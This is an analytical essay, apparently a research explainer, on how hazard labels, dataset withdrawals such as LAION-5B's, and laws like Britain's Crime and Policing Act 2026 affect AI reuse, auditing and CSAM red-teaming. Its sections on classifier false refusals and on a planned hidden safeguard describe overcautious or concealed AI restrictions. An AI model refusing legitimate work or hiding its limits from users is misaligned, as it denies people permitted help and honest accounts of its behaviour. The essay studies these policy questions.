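# Do Hazard Labels on AI Models and Datasets Block Beneficial Reuse and Auditing?

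## What is a hazard label on an AI model or dataset, and what does it set off?

A hazard label formally or publicly designates an artificial intelligence (AI) model, capability or dataset as dangerous. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters learned from examples, and a dataset is a collection of such examples. The usual worry is that someone will use the model or dataset to build a weapon, break into computers or make illegal images. In a recent case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the top grade on the company's own scale.

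Hazard labels matter to people who mean no harm because restrictions often follow them. A restriction is a legal, contractual, technical or institutional limit on who may obtain or use something, and for what. It can stop beneficial reuse, in which people other than the maker use an existing model or dataset for research, defence, medicine or safer products. For example, a vaccine laboratory might download another group's protein model to design a vaccine candidate. A restriction can also stop an independent audit, in which people whom the developer does not control examine a model or dataset. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) mentions a small example in which outsiders used software from the research collective EleutherAI to test OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's online interface and worked out their unpublished sizes.

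It is hard to tell whether labels block beneficial reuse and auditing, because companies also withhold models and data for commercial reasons.

### Hazard and risk

Safety regulators distinguish a hazard, which is a thing's capacity to cause harm, from risk, which combines the chance that it will harm somebody with how serious the harm would be. *What is classification?*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that classifying a chemical identifies its hazards but does not control its risks. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from the Irish regulator, HSA, uses the example of water spilled on a floor. A barrier across the doorway leaves the floor just as slippery, but hardly anyone can slip on it.

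*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* carries the distinction over to AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives a rough formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three terms interact. For an AI model, the hazard is what the model can do, exposure depends on who can access it and how, and vulnerability is how poorly defended the possible victims are.

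In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) bring this closer to a calculation. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then scale the AI-enabled harm by how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, and access for approved users counts as less. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can count as more than 1 because users can remove its safeguards. To use invented numbers, if approved-user access scored 0.1 and open weights scored 2, the same model's expected harm would be twenty times higher with open weights than with approved-user access, but a label based on its capabilities would not change. Anterola and colleagues' own release scores are also assumptions, and they say this is where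 their evidence is weakest.

Most company labels rest on capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative, capability-based or both. OpenAI's "High" label for cybersecurity applies when a model can remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Google DeepMind's equivalent applies when a model would help attackers enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model can meet OpenAI's test without meeting Google DeepMind's.

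A label based on hazard alone doesn't account for who is using the model or for marginal risk, the danger something adds beyond what people can already do by other means. An answer about viral mutations might help a vaccine designer or a bioterrorist, and the model's grade is the same in both cases. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian version of a TIME article, reports that many chatbots refuse to tell anyone which mutations make COVID spread more easily. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, says this is frustrating for researchers but thinks it is the right decision.

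There is a reasonable case for basing restrictions on hazard alone. Authorities already restrict some chemicals this way, including mutagens, which damage DNA directly, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Downloadable models are similar in that nobody controls the exposure once a file is out. The parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker first opened a hosted version, according to Solaiman. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked one week after the company began taking requests for access, according to Brammer's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023). When a model leaks that quickly, vetting the first applicants gives the developer little idea of who will end up with it. The argument is much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can check who is asking for access and cut them off.

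### Who issues labels

Developers issue the most detailed labels under their frontier safety frameworks, which define grades of danger and pair them with safeguards. Grades from different frameworks are not equivalent, even when they have the same name. The table draws on a list of frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026); some companies have since revised theirs.

| Developer | Label | What the label sets off |
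|---|---|---|
| Meta | High | No release |
| OpenAI | High | Security controls and safeguards |
| Microsoft | High | Further review and mitigations |
| Naver | High risk | No deployment |
| Nvidia | MR1 or MR2 | Engineers document the test results |

An outside researcher can learn very little from a company's "High" rating of its own model without knowing whose scale the company used.

On Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, owners can tag a page as not for all audiences, and visitors then see a notice that they can click through. Scientific bodies use publication rules. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces a standard conference checklist on which authors report what safeguards accompany any release with a high risk for misuse. The checklist's examples are very broad categories, namely language models, image generators and scraped datasets, but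 authors need only make a best-faith effort.

Some laws create hazard labels. The European Union's AI Act labels a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it crosses a computing threshold or the European Commission designates it. Export authorities decide which technologies need a government licence before they can be sent abroad or shared with foreign nationals.

### From label to restriction

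Someone labels an AI model or dataset as hazardous, and a rule makes that label trigger a restriction. An exemption may then excuse some people from the restriction.

Anthropic went through all four with its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The label was AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a grade for models that might substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. But its policy required the higher standard for any model it could not place sufficiently far below the threshold, and allowed it to apply the standard early as a precaution.

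The restrictions were more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters from theft, and classifiers to screen for weapons-related exchanges. Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. Anthropic aimed them at long, detailed help with weapons work, not at single facts such as the formula of the nerve agent sarin. It acknowledged that they might still block legitimate queries, an error known as a false refusal.

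Anthropic exempts some users by giving them access to models whose output these classifiers do not restrict. A plan it published in October 2024 named two criteria for adjusting safeguards in this way: how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial the intended use is. The exemption therefore depends partly on who the user is, which the label does not cover, so it may matter more than the label to a legitimate researcher.

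The European label instead adds duties for the developer and does not ban anything by itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting its conditions and may argue that the label should not apply to its model. If the Commission designates a model by decision, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Open-source developers are normally exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, including technical documentation, but BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* notes that they lose this exemption once their model counts as a systemic risk.

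Other labels only inform. A researcher who reads a click-through notice on a dataset page can still use the data. A cautious ethics board may act on the notice, but no rule requires it to.

Automatic triggers may discourage companies from applying a label. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause, though it kept the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. If this argument is right, the absence of a label is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

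Restrictions reach researchers by seven main routes:

- Withdrawal removes a model or dataset from its public home, as happened to LAION-5B, a vast set of links to images.
- Criminal law can make it an offence to hold the material at all, as most countries do with child sexual abuse material (CSAM).
- Contract terms forbid certain uses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who enforce them by closing accounts can hinder safety research by accident.
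- Classifiers block requests by content, sometimes across whole subjects such as biology or cybersecurity.
- Limited release keeps a model for chosen users, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
- Export control can bar foreign nationals from a model, and after a US order of June 2026 the only practical way to comply, in the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, in *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation*, was to take the model down for everyone.
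- Institutions that fear liability may hold back work that the law permits, a danger wherever researchers cannot tell which rules cover them, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) describes such uncertainty under the European Act.

### Did the label block the project?

A researcher may be unable to get a model, or may get a refusal from it, for reasons other than a hazard label. Four questions help determine whether a label is the cause.

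*Did a rule tied to the label apply?* If so, a framework, statute or contract should contain a clause that imposes the restriction because of the label. Sometimes the researcher cannot find out. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with developing advanced language models without letting users see that it was doing so. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* reports that AI researchers objected and the company made the safeguard visible. Under the original plan, someone who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model had been restricted or had simply failed.

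A hazard label can only have caused a restriction that came after it, so dates help identify the cause. According to OpenAI's account of Astra, the company had two alarms within weeks of each other: an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI paused some of its research computing immediately after the incident. On August 7 it decided that Astra might be "Critical", and it then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The incident clearly led to the first pause, and the label to the added monitoring. It is harder to tell why some research workloads were still on hold later that month, because OpenAI was tightening its security for both reasons. Dates can also rule out a label as the cause. Solaiman lists DeepMind's Gopher and Google's Imagen among fully closed systems, but both predate the first company safety framework,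 which appeared in September 2023. No framework grade can have closed them, although informal worries about misuse may have played a part.

Comparing labelled work with similar unlabelled work helps show whether a label caused a restriction, because developers also withhold material for other reasons. They withhold training data because of intellectual property, consent and privacy, and they withhold training code to protect themselves from competitors as well as to prevent misuse. If a company refuses outsiders the training data for all its models, an auditor who cannot get the data for a labelled one has lost nothing to the label. If the company withholds the data only for the labelled model, the label is much more likely to be the cause, provided the models are otherwise alike. They often are not, since the labelled model tends to be the newest and the most commercially valuable.

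A hazard label's effect on a researcher depends partly on whether they can switch to a substitute. Fable 5 passed sensitive questions on biology and cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A biologist whose question Opus 4.8 could answer well lost little, but one who needed the stronger model might have lost a few hours' work or the whole project. Auditors are usually worse placed, because they have to examine a particular model to find out whether it is safe.

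## What happens to research when a dataset is withdrawn as harmful?

An auditor who wants to know why a model misbehaves often has to look at its training data. If that dataset is withdrawn, the audit may have to stop even though the model is still online. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, which the nonprofit LAION compiled in 2022.

Each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries paired an image's web address with its alt text, the description a web page supplies for blind readers. Entries also included details such as the image's size and a computed estimate of whether it was explicit. The dataset didn't contain the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it had to download them from those addresses. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used part of the dataset.

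### How Stanford searched for abuse images

In September 2023 an outsider told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online harms, that the dataset seemed to contain problematic images and that nobody had acted on the warning. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, investigated. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that people had shared anecdotes about such material for some time but could not legally search for it. His team therefore designed a search that did not require them to view any images.

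The search relied on hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the image changes. A perceptual hash still matches a similar picture. Child-protection bodies keep lists of hashes for known CSAM. The team combined several methods:

1. They picked the entries that LAION's own estimates rated most explicit and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks images against perceptual hashes of known CSAM.
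2. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff could view and classify them.
3. They looked for entries whose content resembled the confirmed images, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
4. They ran a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn to pick out possible CSAM that was on no list, and C3P checked the highest-scoring images.
5. They compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

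The team went through more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image Generators* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that they found 3,226 suspected items and that outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. That is about one validated item for every 5.8 million entries in the full dataset. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. Thiel's gut feeling was that it could be two to five times what he had found.

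LAION took down LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, on 19 December, the day before Thiel (2023) published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. LAION (2023) called the takedown temporary and said it wanted to make the datasets safe before republishing them. There is little doubt that safety concerns caused the withdrawal. Commercial secrecy does not explain it, because LAION had published the data freely for more than a year.

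LAION later complained that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn the maker first, but LAION had earlier warnings. According to 404 Media, its leaders had discussed the possibility of CSAM in their datasets as early as 2021. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had flagged some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

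### Removing the links without publishing them

Thiel had first hoped to delete the bad entries and republish the rest. But LAION-5B was stored in a system that records every change, so deleting a few thousand links would have created a public list of them, which anyone looking for abuse images could have used.

Checking the whole dataset through PhotoDNA was not practical either. Thiel recalled a default limit of five queries a second, and at that speed checking 5.85 billion links would take about 37 years.

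LAION had a faster method, partly by luck, because in early 2023 it had computed hashes of the images behind its links to stop anyone from tampering with the dataset by swapping in different pictures. It could now compare those hashes with the child-protection bodies' lists without opening any links. LAION (2024) reports that C3P supplied 14 million hashes, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 2.2 million, and Thiel supplied 3,114. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the Foundation's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Many of these matches overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including Stanford's 1,008.

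LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says this figure disproves claims that the dataset had many thousands. But the bound only covers images that these bodies already knew about, and exact hashes miss cropped or resized copies of known images. Thiel's higher guess included ambiguous, unlisted material, so the two figures can both be right.

On 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the takedown, LAION reissued the dataset in two versions as Re-LAION-5B. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries that LAION's software rated almost certainly unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most pornography. Even the "research" version therefore leaves out about 29,000 entries for every link that matched a list.

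A laboratory with an old copy can clean it without downloading the whole dataset again. It compares the copy with Re-LAION-5B and deletes whatever is missing from the new version. Because the cut was so large, the comparison turns up tens of millions of entries and doesn't reveal which 2,236 were the dangerous ones. New users have to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

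Cleaning and reissuing a dataset is a good remedy, but it took LAION eight months, even with the hashes ready and partners who would share their lists. Many dataset makers lack these advantages.

### What auditors could and could not do

Outsiders had learned a lot from LAION's data before the takedown. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed ordinary words into its search page and got pornographic images for many terms connected with women. To check whether the search software was the cause, they downloaded the captions and found the word "Desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, in 34,516 of them. Of those entries, 11,782 also had a word such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or link, but LAION's own filter had marked only 164 of the 11,782 as unsafe. The word list was crude, since it included "hot"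 and "adult", but that cannot explain such a large gap.

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a bigger dataset was a cleaner one. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and had a program score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure was

Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions that score above a threshold) ÷ (captions sampled)

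With the threshold at 0.5, the rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger set, which contradicts the belief that size alone cancels out bad data. But this is a relative increase in a small number. Hateful captions, the most common kind, peaked at about 0.6% of the smaller sample and 0.7% of the larger one.

Nobody outside Google or OpenAI could run the same test on the datasets behind ALIGN and CLIP, two well-known image-and-text models, because the companies had never released the data, not because of a hazard label.

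Between December 2023 and August 2024, newcomers could not get LAION-5B from LAION either. Without an unofficial copy, they could not repeat these counts or trace a generator's behavior back to its training images. The models stayed in use. Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models were derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and nine days after his report he knew of no platform that had removed any. He thought most of the harm lay in the models. He also said that some people still needed to study how the abuse material had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5, although testing a model for CSAM carries its own legal risks.

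Researchers who already had the data could continue to study it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a copy they had collected in September 2022, when 90.7% of the images were still available. They used software to find almost 200 million people in the images and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. People labeled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict.

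For each of several thousand words, such as "sailor", the team then measured how often images captioned with the word showed women and how strongly a model linked the word with women. A straight-line fit from the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP-type models and Stable Diffusion. Earlier researchers had to compare models with stand-ins such as US employment statistics, so they could not tell whether a bias came from the training data.

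A team starting from scratch in early 2024 would have struggled to do this study because of the withdrawal and dead links. Links keep breaking whether or not the list is withdrawn, so each month offline left fewer images to recover afterwards.

Re-LAION-5B does not fully replace the original for auditors. It lacks tens of millions of the most explicit entries, which are the ones that matter for explaining why early versions of Stable Diffusion sexualise women so readily. A count of pornography in the "research-safe" version would badly understate how much was in those models' training data. For training a new model, the cleaned dataset is probably better than the original.

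### NudeNet

The NudeNet dataset contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to build software that detects nudity, for instance to block explicit pictures on websites. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material depicting minors. More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, according to the Centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*.

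That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher share than Stanford validated in LAION-5B. NudeNet also contained the pictures themselves, so anyone who downloaded it had abuse images on their disk. C3P looked only for material it had seen before.

C3P counted more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. After C3P sent a removal notice, the images disappeared from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers that had offered the dataset since June 2019. The notice did not withdraw the classifiers, so if the 50 works are typical, most of the academic users could continue their work without the images.

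Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing what was in it, and Google suspended his accounts for child abuse content. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he told a child-safety organisation about the dataset, which eventually led to its removal, but that he could not get into his accounts for months.

Google acted against Russo because of the illegal images in the dataset, which carried no hazard label at the time. His case is therefore not an example of a label hurting an innocent developer. A warning on the download page would have protected him.

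### Copies without warnings

Datasets often stay in circulation after their makers withdraw them, as happened with MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Tiny Images. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photographs of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary people who had never agreed to take part. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University's campus, which researchers used to develop software that follows a person from camera to camera. Companies linked to mass surveillance had used both datasets. *Large image datasets* (2020), by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, revealed that some of the 80 million small pictures in Tiny Images had racist and misogynistic labels.

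The table combines findings from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) and *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021).

| Dataset and year withdrawn | What the makers said | Did they ask people to stop using it? | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, 2019 | "The research challenge is over" | No | Full copies, derived datasets and trained models |
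| DukeMTMC, 2019 | An apology in the student newspaper for breaking research-ethics rules | No | Derived datasets |
| Tiny Images, 2020 | A public letter about offensive content | Yes, and to delete copies | Copies, and datasets based on it such as CIFAR-10 |

Peng and colleagues measured how much researchers used the first two datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after they were withdrawn. They read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its main derivatives. In papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which suggests hundreds of uses in all. They acknowledge that some of those projects had probably begun before the withdrawals.

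Most of these researchers used derived datasets or models trained by others instead of the original datasets. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were of derived datasets, mainly a cropped version for recognising the same person in different pictures. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses were of the original, 17 were of derived datasets and 26 were of models that others had trained on it.

People who shared models trained on a withdrawn dataset often left out its restrictions. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but only 3 of 21 GitHub pages offering models trained on the dataset repeated that condition. The licence itself disappeared when Microsoft took down the dataset's website. A student who downloaded one of these models in 2020 might not have known there was a problem. Luccioni and colleagues point out that users of a withdrawn dataset may face legal liability even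 if they use it unwittingly.

By contrast, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. Use may have fallen, but the low count could also reflect a different search method. This later study searched for the dataset's name through Google, which could easily miss a model whose page doesn't mention its training data.

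Recent work on retracted scientific papers suggests that warnings still get separated from the material they concern. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scientific text for training language models. In 115 of 145 cases, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Datasets can lose their warnings in a similar way, when somebody copies the content but the notice stays on the publisher's page.

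*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that repositories keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset, with the reasons for the withdrawal and instructions for anyone who still has the data. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes visible version numbers for the tests that developers use to compare models, so that readers can tell when a result comes from an outdated version. Neither measure would update copies on file-sharing sites, but both would help researchers who check whether a dataset or test is still current.

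### Victims and careful researchers

The case for taking LAION-5B down holds whatever share of it was illegal, because each live link to CSAM led to a record of a real child's abuse, and everyone who downloaded the images made another copy. The victims had no say in this and could not find out who had their pictures. In his report, Thiel was especially concerned about images that appeared repeatedly, because they could reinforce a particular victim's likeness in a model.

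Thiel also knew of at least five cases within a couple of months in which people seemed to have used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make explicit images of schoolchildren. It is unclear how much the CSAM in the training data contributed. Thiel wrote that it probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex. Removing the dataset did not change models that already had this ability.

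The audit helped victims by reporting the addresses Thiel's team found to child-protection bodies, so that the images could be removed from the web. The team could do this because LAION had published its list of image addresses. Fortune (2023) notes that Stanford scanned only LAION's data, so other public datasets may contain similar images. Thiel suspected that closed datasets did too, to varying degrees.

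Ordinary AI research doesn't need the 2,236 matched links. The interests of victims and researchers conflicted only over access to the other 5.8 billion entries while the dataset was being cleaned. These facts justified the takedown, but most of the disruption to research was avoidable. Thiel said LAION could have filtered out all the known CSAM if it had consulted a child-safety organisation while building the dataset. LAION now recommends that others consult such organisations.

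Withdrawal probably burdens careful users most. LAION asked everyone with a copy of its withdrawn dataset to delete it or clean it themselves. A laboratory that deleted its copy had to wait until August 2024 for a replacement, while one that ignored the request could keep using the data. MS-Celeb-1M was also soon available again to anyone determined to find it, because somebody uploaded it to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

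The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, though. Peng and colleagues counted papers that used withdrawn data but could not count the projects that researchers dropped, so their work doesn't measure the burden on careful people. Many of the researchers who kept using the data weren't careless either, since they had used a derived dataset or model whose page may have carried no warning. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets (2025)* warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability, so careful users also benefit, since hearing of a withdrawal in time may save them from serious trouble.

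Publishers who are open about their data may bear a larger burden. LAION had to take its dataset offline for eight months because outsiders could inspect it, while companies with secret datasets faced no such inspection. Thiel noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training data. Possible reasons include fear of another scandal, copyright lawsuits and competition.

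Luccioni and colleagues propose a framework that would have made withdrawal less disruptive for auditors. It asks a maker who withdraws a dataset to publish the reasons, a timetable, a way to appeal, and how researchers can get access to a protected copy, because withdrawn data can still be useful as evidence or for study. For DukeMTMC, a university could hold the protected copy under its ordinary ethics rules. The original LAION-5B is harder to archive because even its list of links can lead to illegal images. An archive could remove the entries matched to illegal images and keep the links to other explicit material for auditors who need them.

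## Can anyone lawfully test whether a model makes child abuse imagery?

A model may still be able to produce CSAM after its training dataset has been cleaned. Developers usually look for such faults by red teaming, which means trying to make a system produce harmful results so that they can fix it. A successful test for CSAM leaves the tester in possession of a new illegal image. Very few people can run such a test and be confident that they are acting lawfully. Britain has passed an Act that could protect approved testers, but only once ministers have made further rules.

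### Why a successful test is a crime

British law forbids making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material, including images made by AI. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies are either legally blocked from testing whether a model can produce such material or face significant legal risk if they do. So they can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

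A tester who asks a model for an illegal image and gets one has made it deliberately, even if the aim was to stop others from doing so. A prosecutor might decline to bring charges, or a court might accept a defence, but the tester has to risk prosecution first.

American law is less uniform. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. This distinction is little help to testers, who can't know beforehand which kind of image a model will return.

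The image is illegal even if everybody considers the model harmless, so removing a hazard label from the model would not make the test lawful.

There are good reasons for such strict laws. Offenders use AI to make abuse images of real children, including children they know, for grooming and blackmail. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). A test could also produce a likeness of a victim whose pictures were in the training data. And the law would be hard to enforce if anyone caught with such images could escape by claiming to be a researcher. But the rise in these images is also a reason to check models before their public release.

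### Do companies really hold back?

The main evidence that the law impedes this testing comes from a 2025 study co-written by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* lists among its main findings that legal risk is hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models.

The team interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, mostly in the United States. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, gives the breakdown:

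| Interviewees | Number |
|---|---|
| Staff of nongovernmental organisations | 9 |
| Staff of online platforms, including AI companies | 8 |
| Groups that train schools in online safety | 8 |
| Academics | 7 |
| Current and former law enforcement officers | 6 |
| State legislators and their aides | 4 |
| Staff of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) | 3 |
| US government employees | 2 |
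| Victims | 2 |
| A victim's parent, a victim's lawyer and a teacher | 3 |

Much of the study concerned schools and apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, which explains the mix of interviewees. At most eight worked for platforms, and not all of those platforms built models. No company that sells red teaming agreed to an interview. The researchers found many of their interviewees through existing contacts. The study is therefore decent evidence that legal fears affect some companies, but it can't show how many tests they dropped or how many faults they missed as a result.

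Thorn, the child-safety group whose classifier Stanford used on LAION-5B, supports the finding. Its engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and view the images, whereas an ordinary software team could look at the errors itself and try again the same day.

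Some testing does happen. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material. In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai were among the companies that committed to Thorn's principles, which include red teaming for CSAM. Few companies discuss what they do, perhaps because a detailed description could be read as admitting a crime. This makes it hard to judge the size of the problem.

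Testing may also be weak because some companies don't much want to do it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about an article Pfefferkorn wrote for the New York Times, agrees with her that the law limits testers, but its author doubts that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, is very interested in making its model safer. Legal protection would remove an obstacle for companies that want to test, and the rest could no longer use the law as an excuse.

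### Britain's new offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets models as well as images. It criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers a downloadable file or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

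The government wanted the offence because offenders were altering ordinary models to make them better at producing abuse images, and sometimes selling the results. The images were already illegal, but the altered models were not. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF found a web page linking to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. It is hard to see any beneficial reuse of such models for the law to block.

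The factsheet also says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse. The Act's wording broadly supports this, since a general image generator is not "made or adapted" for abuse images just because someone can misuse it. Websites that host other people's models are also protected if they didn't know what a file was and removed it promptly once they found out.

Auditors face more legal risk. If a researcher downloads a suspicious model to find out what it is for, and it turns out to be an abuse-image generator, the researcher possesses an illegal object even without having produced any images. The Act offers a defence to people who didn't know and had no cause to suspect what they had, but a researcher who chose the model because it looked suspicious could hardly use that defence.

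Another defence covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world. An auditor might well qualify, but would have to prove it after being charged. This defence also applies only to the offence concerning models, so it would not by itself excuse any images the test produced. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, have their own defences.

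This offence works much like a hazard label, but it can lead to a prison sentence. Once a model counts as a child sexual abuse image-generator, merely having it is a crime unless a defence applies.

### Who can become an authorised tester?

Section 111 of the Act allows the Secretary of State to create defences for testers by regulations. Only people the Secretary of State has authorised could use these defences. They could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or test whether it could be used that way. The first purpose suits the study of suspicious models, and the second suits safety checks on ordinary ones.

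The Act doesn't restrict authorisation to any profession or type of organisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates, and the memorandum adds that officials in the Home Office or another department could qualify. University researchers and independent auditors are not ruled out, but they have no guarantee of authorisation.

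The defences could cover a long list of offences. Those concerning children include making, distributing and possessing indecent images, possessing an image-generator, and possessing a manual on child abuse. Others concern extreme pornography, obscene publications, and sharing or faking intimate images of adults. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, and ministers can amend all three lists by regulations.

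The list has to be long because a single test can break several laws. The tester may make an image, store it and send it to a colleague who can repair the model. Even a careful report on how a safeguard failed might break the law, because another part of the Act extends the law on abuse manuals to advice about creating the images. A defence that covered the image but not the report would leave the tester at risk of prosecution.

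Authorisation may come with conditions, and the Secretary of State may charge fees to recover costs. The regulations can let ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government also said it would bring together experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect the wellbeing of researchers, who may have to view the material they find.

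Parliament must approve the regulations, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), but it does not vote on each authorisation. The Home Office says new testers need to be approved quickly, and compares authorising them to making a contractual or regulatory decision. This is a reasonable way to avoid delay, but it gives ministers a lot of control over who may examine the models.

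### Which parts are in force?

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but its parts start on different dates. Under the commencement section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the testing power and its list of offences took effect on 29 June. The offence concerning models takes effect only when ministers set a date, and Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own. In late August 2026, the official text still marked the offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force. In its July guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law firm DWF expected the government to start further parts of the Act in stages.

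The power is in force, but it gives a tester no defence until ministers have made the regulations and then authorised that particular tester. Until then, a developer who produces an illegal image during a test is no better protected than before the Act.

If the offence takes effect before anyone is authorised to test models, people who study suspicious models will have to rely on the offence's narrower defences. Ministers could avoid this by authorising the first testers before bringing the offence into force.

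### The United States

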